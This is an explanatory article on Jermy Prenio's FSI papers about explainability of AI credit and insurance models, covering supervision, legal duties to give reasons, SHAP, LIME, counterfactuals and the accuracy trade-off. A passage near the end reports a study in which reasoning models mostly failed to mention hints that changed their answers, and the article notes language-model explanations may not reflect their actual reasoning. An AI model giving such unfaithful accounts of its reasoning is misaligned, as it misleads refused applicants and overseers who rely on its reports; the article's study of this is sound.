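# Jermy Prenio on AI explainability and model performance in finance

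## Prenio's papers and what they mean by explainability

Banks and insurers use models to decide who gets a loan or a policy and at what price, to spot fraud, and to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A growing number of these models use artificial intelligence (AI), and some are black box models, too complex for a human to trace how the inputs produced the output. Regulators call this the problem of explainability. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and insurers, have been working out for several years how much explainability to require.

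Jermy Prenio has co-written three papers on that question. He is a Principal Adviser at the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that supports financial supervisors. The BIS and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, founded the FSI in 1999, according to WatersTechnology's *Financial Stability Institute Names New Chair*. Prenio joined in 2016 and writes mainly about technology, according to the BIS's *Jermy Prenio* page. Earlier, he was a regulator in the Philippines, where he headed the task force that brought in the Basel II bank rules. He also worked at the Institute of International Finance in Washington, where he led the drafting of the banking industry's views on international regulation.

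### The three papers

For *Humans keeping AI in check*, Prenio and Yong (2021) compared policy documents on AI from nine jurisdictions, along with some cross-industry guidance, and interviewed four authorities. They found the same five principles nearly everywhere: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Jeffery Yong is an actuary and a Principal Adviser at the FSI, according to the BIS's *Jeffery Yong* page.

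Three years later, both men returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024). They updated the survey with newer guidance from seven jurisdictions and examined what enforcing that guidance would involve. Their test case was underwriting, the decision whether to give an applicant a loan or insurance, and at what price.

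The third paper, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), deals only with explainability and is more opinionated than the first two, proposing changes to the rules. Co-author Fernando Restoy chairs the FSI. Only Prenio and Yong are named on all three papers, and nothing in them shows who wrote what. Each carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

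The September 2025 paper appears to be Prenio's latest on explainability. His June 2025 brief, *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), is about supervisors' own use of generative AI. Crisanto, Currat and colleagues (2026) wrote the FSI's March 2026 paper on AI and data, *In data we trust?*, and thank Prenio for his help. The programme of the ECB's *Supervision innovators conference* (2026) lists him on a panel about digital resilience.

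### From an applicant's data to a decision

A lender deciding on a loan estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. Crisanto and colleagues list the usual evidence as credit history, income, job stability and other debts. A life insurer looks at medical history, lifestyle and age. A model takes such facts in numerical form and returns a number, such as an estimated probability of default, and the lender refuses applicants whose probability is above a cut-off.

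A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of if-then questions. Suppose a lender uses a tree with three. It refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. It approves the remaining applicants if debt repayments take no more than 40% of their income. If repayments take more, it approves only those who have held the same job for three years. An applicant with no missed payments, repayments at 45% of income and one year in the job is therefore refused, and anyone can follow the branches to see why.

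A neural network works by repeated weighted sums. Each unit in its first layer computes $h = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where the $x$'s are the applicant's data, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are numbers fixed during training, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer produces a single score. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the scores fit what past borrowers did.

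Even a small network of this kind, with 20 inputs and two layers of 50 units, has 3,651 such numbers. The lender can see them all and could redo the arithmetic for any applicant. But income enters all 50 sums in the first layer, and its effect on the score depends on the values of the other inputs, so no single part of the network shows that effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs. Large language models are even harder to explain. GPT-3, an older model, has 175 billion parameters, and because such models pick each word partly at random, the same input can give different outputs.

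### How the definitions changed

In their 2021 paper, Prenio and Yong treated explainability as one of three parts of transparency. They defined it as making transparent how an algorithm arrived at a certain outcome, and added that this rules out "black box" excuses. The second part was auditability, which means documenting the model's development, processes and data. The third was external disclosure, which means telling customers that AI is involved, what data it used, how the data affected the decision and what the consequences are for them. They mentioned interpretability only in a footnote. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, they described explaining a black box as building a second model that mimics it, and interpretability as designing a model from the start so that people can understand it.

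By 2024 interpretability had moved into the main text. Crisanto and colleagues grouped it with explainability and auditability as "internal transparency". They took the distinction between interpretability and explainability from NIST, the US standards body, which uses explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why.

Nine months later, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues swapped the two questions. They define explainability as "the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human", and say that it answers *why* a model made a recommendation, such as accepting a credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and say that it answers *how*. They drew these definitions from a selection of academic papers and acknowledge in a footnote that NIST takes the opposite view. The footnote doesn't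 mention that Prenio and Yong had themselves followed NIST the year before.

The useful distinction in the 2025 definitions is that explainability concerns a model's output and interpretability concerns its machinery. The words "how" and "why" are not much of a guide, since "how did the model come to refuse me?" and "why did the model refuse me?" are close to the same question in ordinary English. The tree above is both interpretable and explainable, because the path through its branches is the machinery and also supplies the reason. The authors hold that every inherently interpretable model is explainable, but not every explainable model is inherently interpretable. The network is not interpretable, but it may still be explainable if someone can describe its behaviour well enough to give a reason for the refusal. This is usually done with the help of a post hoc explanation, which a separate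 technique produces afterwards.

The authors do not use their terms quite consistently. Later in the same paper, they write that an overarching requirement of existing rules is for a model to be explainable "with regard to how it arrived at an outcome", which is interpretability by their own definitions. The definitions they quote from US agencies ("how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs") and from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which refers to the workings of a model, are also closer to interpretability. The difference matters for the lender with the network because it cannot show a supervisor how the model works, but a supervisor who wants a reason for the output might accept a post hoc explanation.

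Either way, the authors treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent", and how much explainability is enough depends on the context and on what the person assessing the model needs. Decision trees show why this is right. Anybody can follow a tree with three questions, but hardly anybody could follow one with four hundred branches, though it is the same kind of model. The authors cite an estimate that people can grasp only about seven rules or nodes. If so, their description of decision trees as "inherently interpretable" holds only for small ones, and they concede in their conclusion that even interpretable models may be challenging to understand.

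### Why supervisors want explanations

Prudential supervisors, who watch over firms' soundness, worry about errors that go unnoticed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which points out that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. They also cite the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' example of an insurer whose model may underprice a risk without anyone noticing until the mistake hurts profits and the balance sheet.

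This concern is greater for regulatory capital, the minimum loss-absorbing funds that a bank or insurer must hold. Some banks calculate part of this requirement with their own models, and they benefit when the result is low. When the Basel Committee first proposed allowing such models in 2001, it warned that a black box that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the ratings or default estimates it produces. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

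Conduct supervisors, who oversee how firms treat customers, look for discrimination. Prenio and Yong relay an example from Luxembourg's regulator: a credit model gives people low scores simply because they belong to groups that rarely got loans in the past. Germany's regulator raised another case, in which a model infers a coming change in someone's life from their spending, and the customer never learns why they were refused a loan. Explanations would help expose both problems, but a supervisor can also compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model. Crisanto and colleagues report that some would rather have regulators judge outputs this way, however the model arrived at them.

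The argument based on risk to the whole financial system is the weakest of these. The 2025 paper says only that a lack of explainability "could potentially contribute" to such risk, mainly by adding to model risk at firms with weak controls. Crisanto and colleagues add that opaque models make it harder for firms and supervisors to see dangers building up. They also list herding, in which many firms act alike because they use similar data and models, but this could happen just as easily with perfectly explainable models.

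### Putting a black box through model risk management

Supervisors address most of these concerns through model risk management (MRM), the governance, documentation, validation and monitoring by which a firm controls the risk that its models are wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six MRM documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They left out guidelines that merely transpose the global standards for capital models. The oldest document was the 2011 US guidance, which the agencies replaced in 2026, and the Canadian one was still a draft. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues infer it in the others from phrases such as "sufficient understanding", which the regulators in many cases wrote without advanced AI in mind.

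Governance comes first. Regulators expect the board and senior management to oversee the firm's MRM, and many also expect them to understand the models and challenge them. Prenio and Yong offered a litmus test for this in 2021: if non-technical board members can understand the general concept of a model, supervisors most likely can too. This is a low bar, because a board may well understand that the network fits patterns in past loans even when nobody at the firm can explain a single refusal.

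The lender must then document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. It can describe the data, layers and training procedure, and file all 3,651 numbers. The logic is harder to document, and the central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants firms to set it out clearly for all stakeholders.

Validation is the hardest requirement for the network to meet. People independent of the developers have to check that the model suits its purpose and is conceptually sound. They can test its predictions on borrowers it has never processed, and it may do very well. But to judge conceptual soundness, they also need grounds for thinking that the relationships inside the model make sense, and here they have little to examine. They may have even less if the lender licensed the network from a vendor, because vendors guard their methods. In a UK survey that the 2025 paper cites, half the respondents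 reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, because of third-party models. Regulators disagree about what to do in such cases. The US agencies let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and watching the output. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms that a third-party model they do not fully understand is not fit for purpose, which, taken literally, would rule out almost any licensed large language model.

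Once the model is running, the lender has to monitor it. Under the 2011 US guidance, business staff who use a model were expected to question its assumptions when the outputs don't seem to make sense, but a neural network has few stated assumptions to question. The lender also needs to know what counts as a "model change", because significant changes to a bank's internal models typically need fresh approval from the supervisor, and some AI models update themselves whenever new data come in. Prenio and Yong argued in 2021 that it makes no sense to treat each adjustment as a change unless performance or outputs shift significantly. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still called the meaning unclear and asked regulators to specify it. The 2021 suggestion also leaves a gap, because a retrained network could be exactly as accurate as before and refuse loans to different people. With a decision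 tree, the lender could compare the old and new versions and see what had changed.

Independent review, in its usual form, is the easiest requirement for the network to meet. Internal auditors generally check whether the firm follows its own MRM framework, so a black-box model can pass if its paperwork is in order. The PRA and the Basel Committee also want an independent review of whether the model itself is sound, and those reviewers face the same problem as the validators.

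Firms rate each model's risk by its importance, its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and its possible effect on customers, and apply these steps more strictly to riskier models. An opaque model in a high-stakes use will probably get a high rating, so the explainability requirements are strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. The authors find this "somewhat ironic", though it is roughly what risk-based rules should do.

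All of these steps are meant for the firm's own staff and its supervisor. The existing guidelines do not explicitly cover the lender's obligations to an applicant it has refused, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think they should.

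## What customers and supervisors each need explained

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against their application. The lender's validators and its supervisor want to know whether the model is sound for everyone who applies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match the first need to local explanations, which identify the inputs that drove a single decision, and the second to global explanations, which describe how the model behaves overall. They point out that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences.

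An explanation of a single decision cannot replace an explanation of the whole model, or vice versa. A lender could give every refused applicant an accurate reason while its model underestimated the risk of all self-employed borrowers. A chart showing that debt matters most across the whole loan book doesn't help an applicant who was refused because of low income.

Prenio and his co-authors suggest telling customers plainly what would have changed the outcome, for example that the lender would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's debt had been 15% lower. Customers also need a way to act on what they learn, which Prenio and Yong discussed in 2021 as "external accountability". Their example was the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which expects firms to let customers ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review, and to take account of verified information that the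 customer adds. Even a crude reason such as "debt" can be useful, because an applicant who hears it may check the lender's records and find that they still include a loan she repaid years ago.

Supervisors need to see much more. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Swiss supervisor FINMA looks at what drives a model's results and how the model behaves under different conditions. For a credit model, this could mean plotting estimated risk against debt and checking for ranges where the estimated risk falls as debt rises. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention plots with a separate curve for each applicant, which can reveal a group for whom the model behaves differently, even when the average curve hides it.

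Prenio and Yong's board-member test provides neither kind of explanation. Their paper also relays a warning from MAS that too much transparency may confuse people or help them exploit a model. The risk of exploitation depends on which factor is disclosed. If a lender reveals that it would have approved an applicant with €10,000 less debt, she could become a safer borrower by paying off that amount, or fool the lender by moving it into her brother's name for a month. Factors that merely correlate with repayment, such as the kind of phone she applied on, are the easiest to game, but applicants also have the most reason to question them. The warning is most convincing for fraud detection, where the person asking for an explanation may be a fraudster.

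### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, explains in its *Comment for 1002.9* that lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and that these must match the factors they actually scored. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted. They can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, which is a much less detailed explanation than the "15% less debt" kind.

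The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied the duty to black box models. Under the circular, lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular and a follow-up on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. According to the National Consumer Law Center, they were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew together, and the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its notice.

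The duty to give reasons for refusal still applies, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but reasons for refusal are not among the three areas of change that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists. A US lender that can't extract reasons from its model therefore still has a legal problem, even though there is no longer a circular stating that complexity is no excuse. One of the 2026 changes arguably makes individual reasons more important. The bureau now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, under which lenders could be liable for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate.

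European law requires fuller explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years about how much information that required. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, wrote that the EU Court of Justice would have to settle the question. The court did so in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment.

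The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

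The EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The firm that uses the system must give the explanation, even if another company built the system.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued insurance guidance in July 2024 that covers explanations to both supervisors and customers. Insurers should not use AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that it does not unfairly or unlawfully discriminate, and the guidance describes statistical measures for checking this. When insurers turn a customer down, they must give details of the information they based the decision on and its source. They can't justify a vague answer by saying that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary.

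Prenio and his co-authors argued in their 2024 paper that consumer protection rules may need updating to state clearly what firms must disclose when they refuse credit or insurance based on AI. They did not say what the disclosure should contain. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since partly settled this question in the EU, while the United States has less guidance on it than when they wrote.

### One refusal explained in three ways

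Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. Its model estimates a 30% risk for an applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €24,000, so the lender refuses her. For a reference applicant who earns €42,000 and owes €8,000, the model estimates a 10% risk. Changing only the reference applicant's income to €30,000 raises the estimate to 14%, while changing only the debt to €24,000 raises it to 18%.

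SHAP divides the 20-point gap between the two factors. The difficulty is that a factor's effect depends on which one changes first. Low income adds 4 points if debt is still low, but 12 if debt is already high. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders, a method called Shapley values that comes from game theory:

| Order of change | Points added by income | Points added by debt |
|---|---|---|
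| Income first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Debt first | 30 − 18 = 12 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| Average | 8 | 12 |

For a set $N$ of $n$ factors, the share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when the factors in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference values. With 20 factors there are more than a million such combinations, so software often estimates the shares instead of computing them all.

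The shares of 8 and 12 add up to 20, but the applicant can't use them to work out what would get her approved. If she earned €42,000, the model would put her at 18% and the lender would approve her, whereas taking income's 8 points off 30 leaves 22, which suggests a refusal. The results differ because 8 of the 20 points appear only when low income and high debt occur together, and SHAP splits those points equally between the two.

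A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have won approval. Bringing either income or debt to the reference level would be enough, but the smallest sufficient change depends on how the model behaves between that level and the applicant's own. Suppose the risk in percent is $10 + 4i + 8d + 8id$, which fits all four figures above, where $i$ and $d$ run from 0 at the reference level to 1 at the applicant's level. Her risk would then fall to exactly 20% with €10,000 more income, €10,000 less debt, or a mixture of about €5,700 of each. A single change is smallest if the lender counts total euros, and the mixture is smallest if the lender measures straight-line distance.

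LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs them through the model, and fits a simpler model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to her. In the simpler model, her risk would fall at a rate of about 12 points for the full income gap and 16 for the full debt gap. These figures are higher than SHAP's because LIME measures how sensitive the original model is at the applicant's own position, where both problems are present. They are less reliable further from that position. Closing both gaps would bring her risk down to 2% according to LIME, but the original model gives 10%.

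The applicant probably gets the most from the counterfactual, because it gives her a target. SHAP shows her that debt contributed more than income, while a US refusal notice could list only "income" and "outstanding debt". A validator learns little from one applicant, but may notice the 8 points from the combination and ask whether past borrowers with low incomes and high debts defaulted often enough to justify them. SHAP values for all applicants would show which factors most affect the model's output in general, but checking whether those factors should have that much influence requires repayment records.

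### How reliable the explanations are

These techniques are already common. In a 2023 European Banking Authority survey, 40% of respondents used Shapley values to explain machine learning models, 28% relied on better reporting and documentation, 20% used graphical tools and 8% used sensitivity analysis. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations, some of them serious.

An explanation can be inaccurate, misrepresenting what the model did, or unstable, changing considerably between nearly identical inputs. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME and SHAP were stable when explaining a simple linear classifier, but gave considerably different explanations for some neighbouring points when explaining a small neural network. In their main tests, they searched for the neighbour whose explanation differed most, so the results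 show that two almost identical applicants can receive different reasons, but not how often this happens.

The third limitation is that an explanation may not hold for a broader population. The fourth is that there is no agreed standard for checking whether an explanation is correct. The last is that misleading explanations can look plausible, and researchers have shown how to manipulate black box models into producing them.

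Bordt and colleagues tested how much these problems matter when the two sides want different things. Their standard example is a bank and a person it has refused. That person may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has little reason to choose a revealing one. They trained a model on a public dataset about income and explained its prediction for one person with four methods, including LIME and two versions of SHAP. The results differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave great weight to the first of the 12 inputs, while another method ranked the ninth highest.

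They then used a German credit risk dataset with 20 inputs per person. For a common type of black box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person using one model and tried them on a second model that had reached the same decision, fewer than half still worked.

The first of these credit results is less damaging than it sounds. A hundred counterfactuals can all be true, just as more income and less debt would both have worked for the applicant above, and anyone with access to the model can check each one by running it. But the lender can choose which ones to give the customer. It could mention the change that is hardest to dispute and leave out the one that reveals an embarrassing factor. The second result is more worrying for customers. Someone who spends a year paying off debt on the lender's advice may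 find that the lender has since replaced its model.

SHAP gives the lender a similar choice, because the lender picks the reference applicant. In a constructed example, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the weight from one factor to another by changing only the comparison group. In the loan example, the applicant's excess risk is 16 points, all due to debt, when the reference applicant also earns €30,000 but owes only €8,000. It is 12 points, all due to income, when the reference applicant owes just as much but earns €42,000. The US commentary on reasons for refusal also lets lenders compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed.

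Newer evidence on credit is somewhat more favourable to SHAP. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?*, which used artificial data to address the lack of a ground truth for checking explanations. The researchers set in advance how much each factor would influence default, trained models on the data, and checked whether the explanations identified the right factors. SHAP generally did better than permutation feature importance, which scrambles one factor at a time and measures how much the predictions worsen. But the results varied considerably with the data and the model, so a good score on artificial loans doesn't establish that a particular lender's explanations are accurate.

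In response to the limitations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms may need several methods for different audiences. This would help a validator, who can investigate when two methods disagree. It could leave customers worse off, because the lender could choose among several explanations unless the supervisor makes it fix the method and the comparison group before it refuses anybody. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. That may suit a supervisor, but it doesn't tell applicants why they were refused.

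### Models bought from a vendor

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals only require feeding altered applications into a model and recording the results, so a lender can use them on a licensed model that it can't inspect. The SHAP values above took just four queries. The 2011 US guidance relied on much the same idea when it accepted substitute tests for vendors' models.

Such tests can produce a reason to give a customer, but they give a validator no information about the training data or the developers' choices. The United Arab Emirates has a rule against models that a firm does not fully understand. This protects a lender from flaws that its own queries would miss, but it also keeps the lender from using a model that performs well if the vendor won't disclose how it works. For a high-stakes decision, it may be better to make disclosure a condition of the purchase. The 2024 paper notes that supervisors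 already expect contracts to require evidence that a model suits the firm's purpose, along with test results and known limitations.

A lender can't query the model when the vendor sells only a finished score, based on data the lender never sees. US lenders must still give applicants specific reasons for the decision. Under the CFPB commentary, it isn't enough to say that the decision relied on a credit report or to list the key factors behind a credit score.

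Technology companies have proposed that the provider answer for the underlying model and the financial firm for how it adapts and uses the model. Prenio and his co-authors doubted in 2024 that this would satisfy customers. A firm may not be able to explain a decision that depends mostly on the underlying model, and customers will blame the firm anyway. If providers had to explain their models to customers directly, financial authorities would need to oversee the providers too.

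### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can give a refused applicant reasons in fluent prose, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these explanations may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer. They mention research by the AI company Anthropic that partially traces the intermediate steps inside one of its models, though such traces are still far from an explanation that could be sent to a customer.

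Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), measured this problem by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not about credit, so the percentages may not apply to a current lending system. But a lender could face the same problem if a stray remark in an applicant's file tipped the model towards refusal and the refusal letter cited her income instead.

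A lender can check for this by running the application many times with and without the remark and comparing how often the model recommends refusal. The repeated runs are necessary because the same input can produce different answers.

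## When a more accurate model is harder to explain

Over the three papers, Prenio and his co-authors have become more willing to accept a model that is hard to explain if it predicts well. In 2021, Prenio and Yong noted only that firms may struggle to balance simplicity against performance. Their example was precision, which for a fraud model is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent. A firm could raise precision by adding elements to the model, but this would make the model harder to explain and disclose. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues called this balance one of the main challenges for firms that use AI, especially in underwriting. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues asked regulators to recognise the trade-off explicitly.

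They propose two steps. The first, which they take from the European Banking Authority, is to make firms avoid unnecessary complexity. Developers who want a complex model would have to justify it against simpler "challenger" models, for example by showing how much better it performs across scenarios with very different inputs. The second is to let regulators waive full compliance for a complex model that falls only a little short of the explainability standard, if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. Regulators would also consider how risky the model's use is.

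A waiver would come with safeguards. The firm might have to test often whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, sometimes with outside testers, and keep monitoring its outputs. It might also need stronger data governance and human oversight. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. If the model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as anyone found a relevant flaw.

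The case for waivers holds only if complex models predict better but are harder to explain, better predictions serve regulators' aims, and safeguards can make up for missing explanations. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Do complex models predict better?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and debts. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when the team could see what the models were doing and use that to find and correct errors in the data.

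Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens tested a wide range of models on nearly 100 datasets for *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023). Simple models did as well as black boxes in most cases, according to INSEAD Knowledge, though a black box may be the only option for tasks such as recognising faces or generating text. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Canadian regulator OSFI and the Global Risk Institute took the view in 2023 that complex models do not always predict more accurately.

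Credit researchers usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who later defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The standard interpretable model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the borrower and converts the total into a probability. Researchers usually compare it with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

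Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026), in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, compared ordinary logistic regression with XGBoost on data from 307,127 borrowers at Nykredit, the Danish bank where Brunholm works. They also built a third model, a logistic regression that uses the daily path of each borrower's balances and credit limits instead of a few summary figures. It scored slightly higher than XGBoost, and did so again on borrowers from later years, but neither difference was statistically significant. With month-end data alone, its AUC fell from 0.8996 to 0.8920, so most of its advantage over ordinary logistic regression came from the daily data. XGBoost had only the summary figures, and might have outscored the third model if it had used the daily paths too.

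In Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, the black box, XGBoost, did much better than logistic regression, beating it by about 0.056 on a public dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) covers 40 datasets on many subjects and includes an interpretable model stronger than logistic regression, the explainable boosting machine. This is a type of generalised additive model, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count as inherently interpretable. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves up, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC over all 40 datasets and came a close second on the 24 that were not artificial.

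| Data | Interpretable model | AUC | Black box model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nykredit borrowers | Logistic regression, summary figures | 0.890 | XGBoost, summary figures | 0.894 |
| Nykredit borrowers | Logistic regression, daily paths | 0.900 | XGBoost, summary figures | 0.894 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Logistic regression | 0.719 | XGBoost | 0.775 |
| 24 real-world datasets, many subjects | Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost | 0.909 |

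The case for complex models is stronger when the data are not a tidy table. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a model at the digital bank Nubank that reads customers' raw transactions with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It improved AUC by 1.25% relative to the bank's existing model, which was also a black box. That was three times the gain of a typical model launch with a significant business effect, and the bank deployed the new model to more than 100 million users. Other firms are doing similar work. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the developers of the PRAGMA family of models trained it on 24 billion banking events and adapted it to credit scoring, among other tasks.

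New models are also improving predictions from ordinary tables of data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 performed best on average, even though the researchers did not tune them for the task. Developers train these models on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The model then takes a lender's data on past borrowers and new applicants together and makes predictions without further training. The gains were largest when the data included few borrowers or few defaults.

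Complex models therefore predict better in some cases, but a carefully built interpretable model often comes close on the kind of data that most lenders use. That makes the choice of challenger crucial. At Nykredit, a developer who wanted XGBoost could compare it with the ordinary logistic regression, which used only three variables, and report a gain that would disappear if the daily-path model were the challenger. Regulators would have to specify who builds the challenger, how much effort they must put into it, and what "significantly" means. With two million test cases, as at Nubank, even a trivial gain can be statistically significant, while a bank with few defaults may be unable to prove a useful one. A minimum gain, measured in money or in wrong decisions avoided, would be a better test.

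### How much accuracy does explainability cost?

A firm can also make a complex model easier to explain while keeping most of its accuracy. One way is to impose monotonicity constraints during training. For example, a constraint could prevent the estimated risk from falling as debt rises, other things being equal. A supervisor would then not have to search for ranges where extra debt lowers the estimate, and an applicant could be sure that paying off debt would never count against her. The constrained model is still a large collection of decision trees, however, and nobody could follow its calculations by hand.

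*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) compared XGBoost with and without such constraints on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. The constraints pushed all borrowers' estimated risk towards the average. Estimates fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for the others, which would explain why the constrained model performed worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite this study as a proposal for improving both prediction and interpretability, but its extended abstract reports a loss of performance.

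The loss is often tiny. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured it on five public datasets with three software libraries. On average, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.1% on more than a million Lending Club loans and by 2.4% on Polish company bankruptcies. The Polish training data covered only about 7,400 companies, and Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 inputs. On the same data, the constraints worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, by 12.9%. This matters for loan prices and bank capital, which depend on the probability itself, not just the ranking of borrowers.

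Large consumer lenders can therefore probably get this kind of explainability with almost no loss of accuracy. They need a waiver less than a bank with a small portfolio of company loans does, and they handle most of the applicants who are owed a reason for a lending decision.

### Who gains from better predictions?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning the best models could stop banks and insurers from managing risks effectively and serving customers better. A lender with a more accurate model makes fewer bad loans, but some customers gain and others lose. Suppose a simple model estimates a 10% risk of default for each of two applicants, and a better one estimates 5% for the first and 15% for the second. If the lender refuses anyone above 12%, it approves both applicants with the simple model but only the first with the better one. If the cut-off is 8%, it refuses both with the simple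 model but approves the first with the better one.

In insurance, a more accurate model lowers premiums for healthy people and raises them for people who are likely to fall ill. That protects the insurer from underpricing but weakens the sharing of risk that many customers expect, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether the model is an improvement.

The gains may also be uneven between social groups. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises a 2022 mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, who found that machine learning expanded credit overall but could widen interest rate gaps between racial groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites Ustun and colleagues, who found that people with lower incomes, less education and more debt face higher barriers to getting a decision reversed.

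Better prediction therefore helps prudential supervisors more reliably than conduct supervisors. Before granting a waiver, regulators could ask how the model changes approvals and prices for each group, as well as how much it improves overall accuracy.

### Can safeguards replace explanations?

Stability tests would expose a model that gives different answers to the same application, and monitoring would show a sudden change in approval rates. But a model that always overestimates the risk of self-employed borrowers could pass both checks indefinitely. Validators might notice the error sooner if they could see how the model uses employment status.

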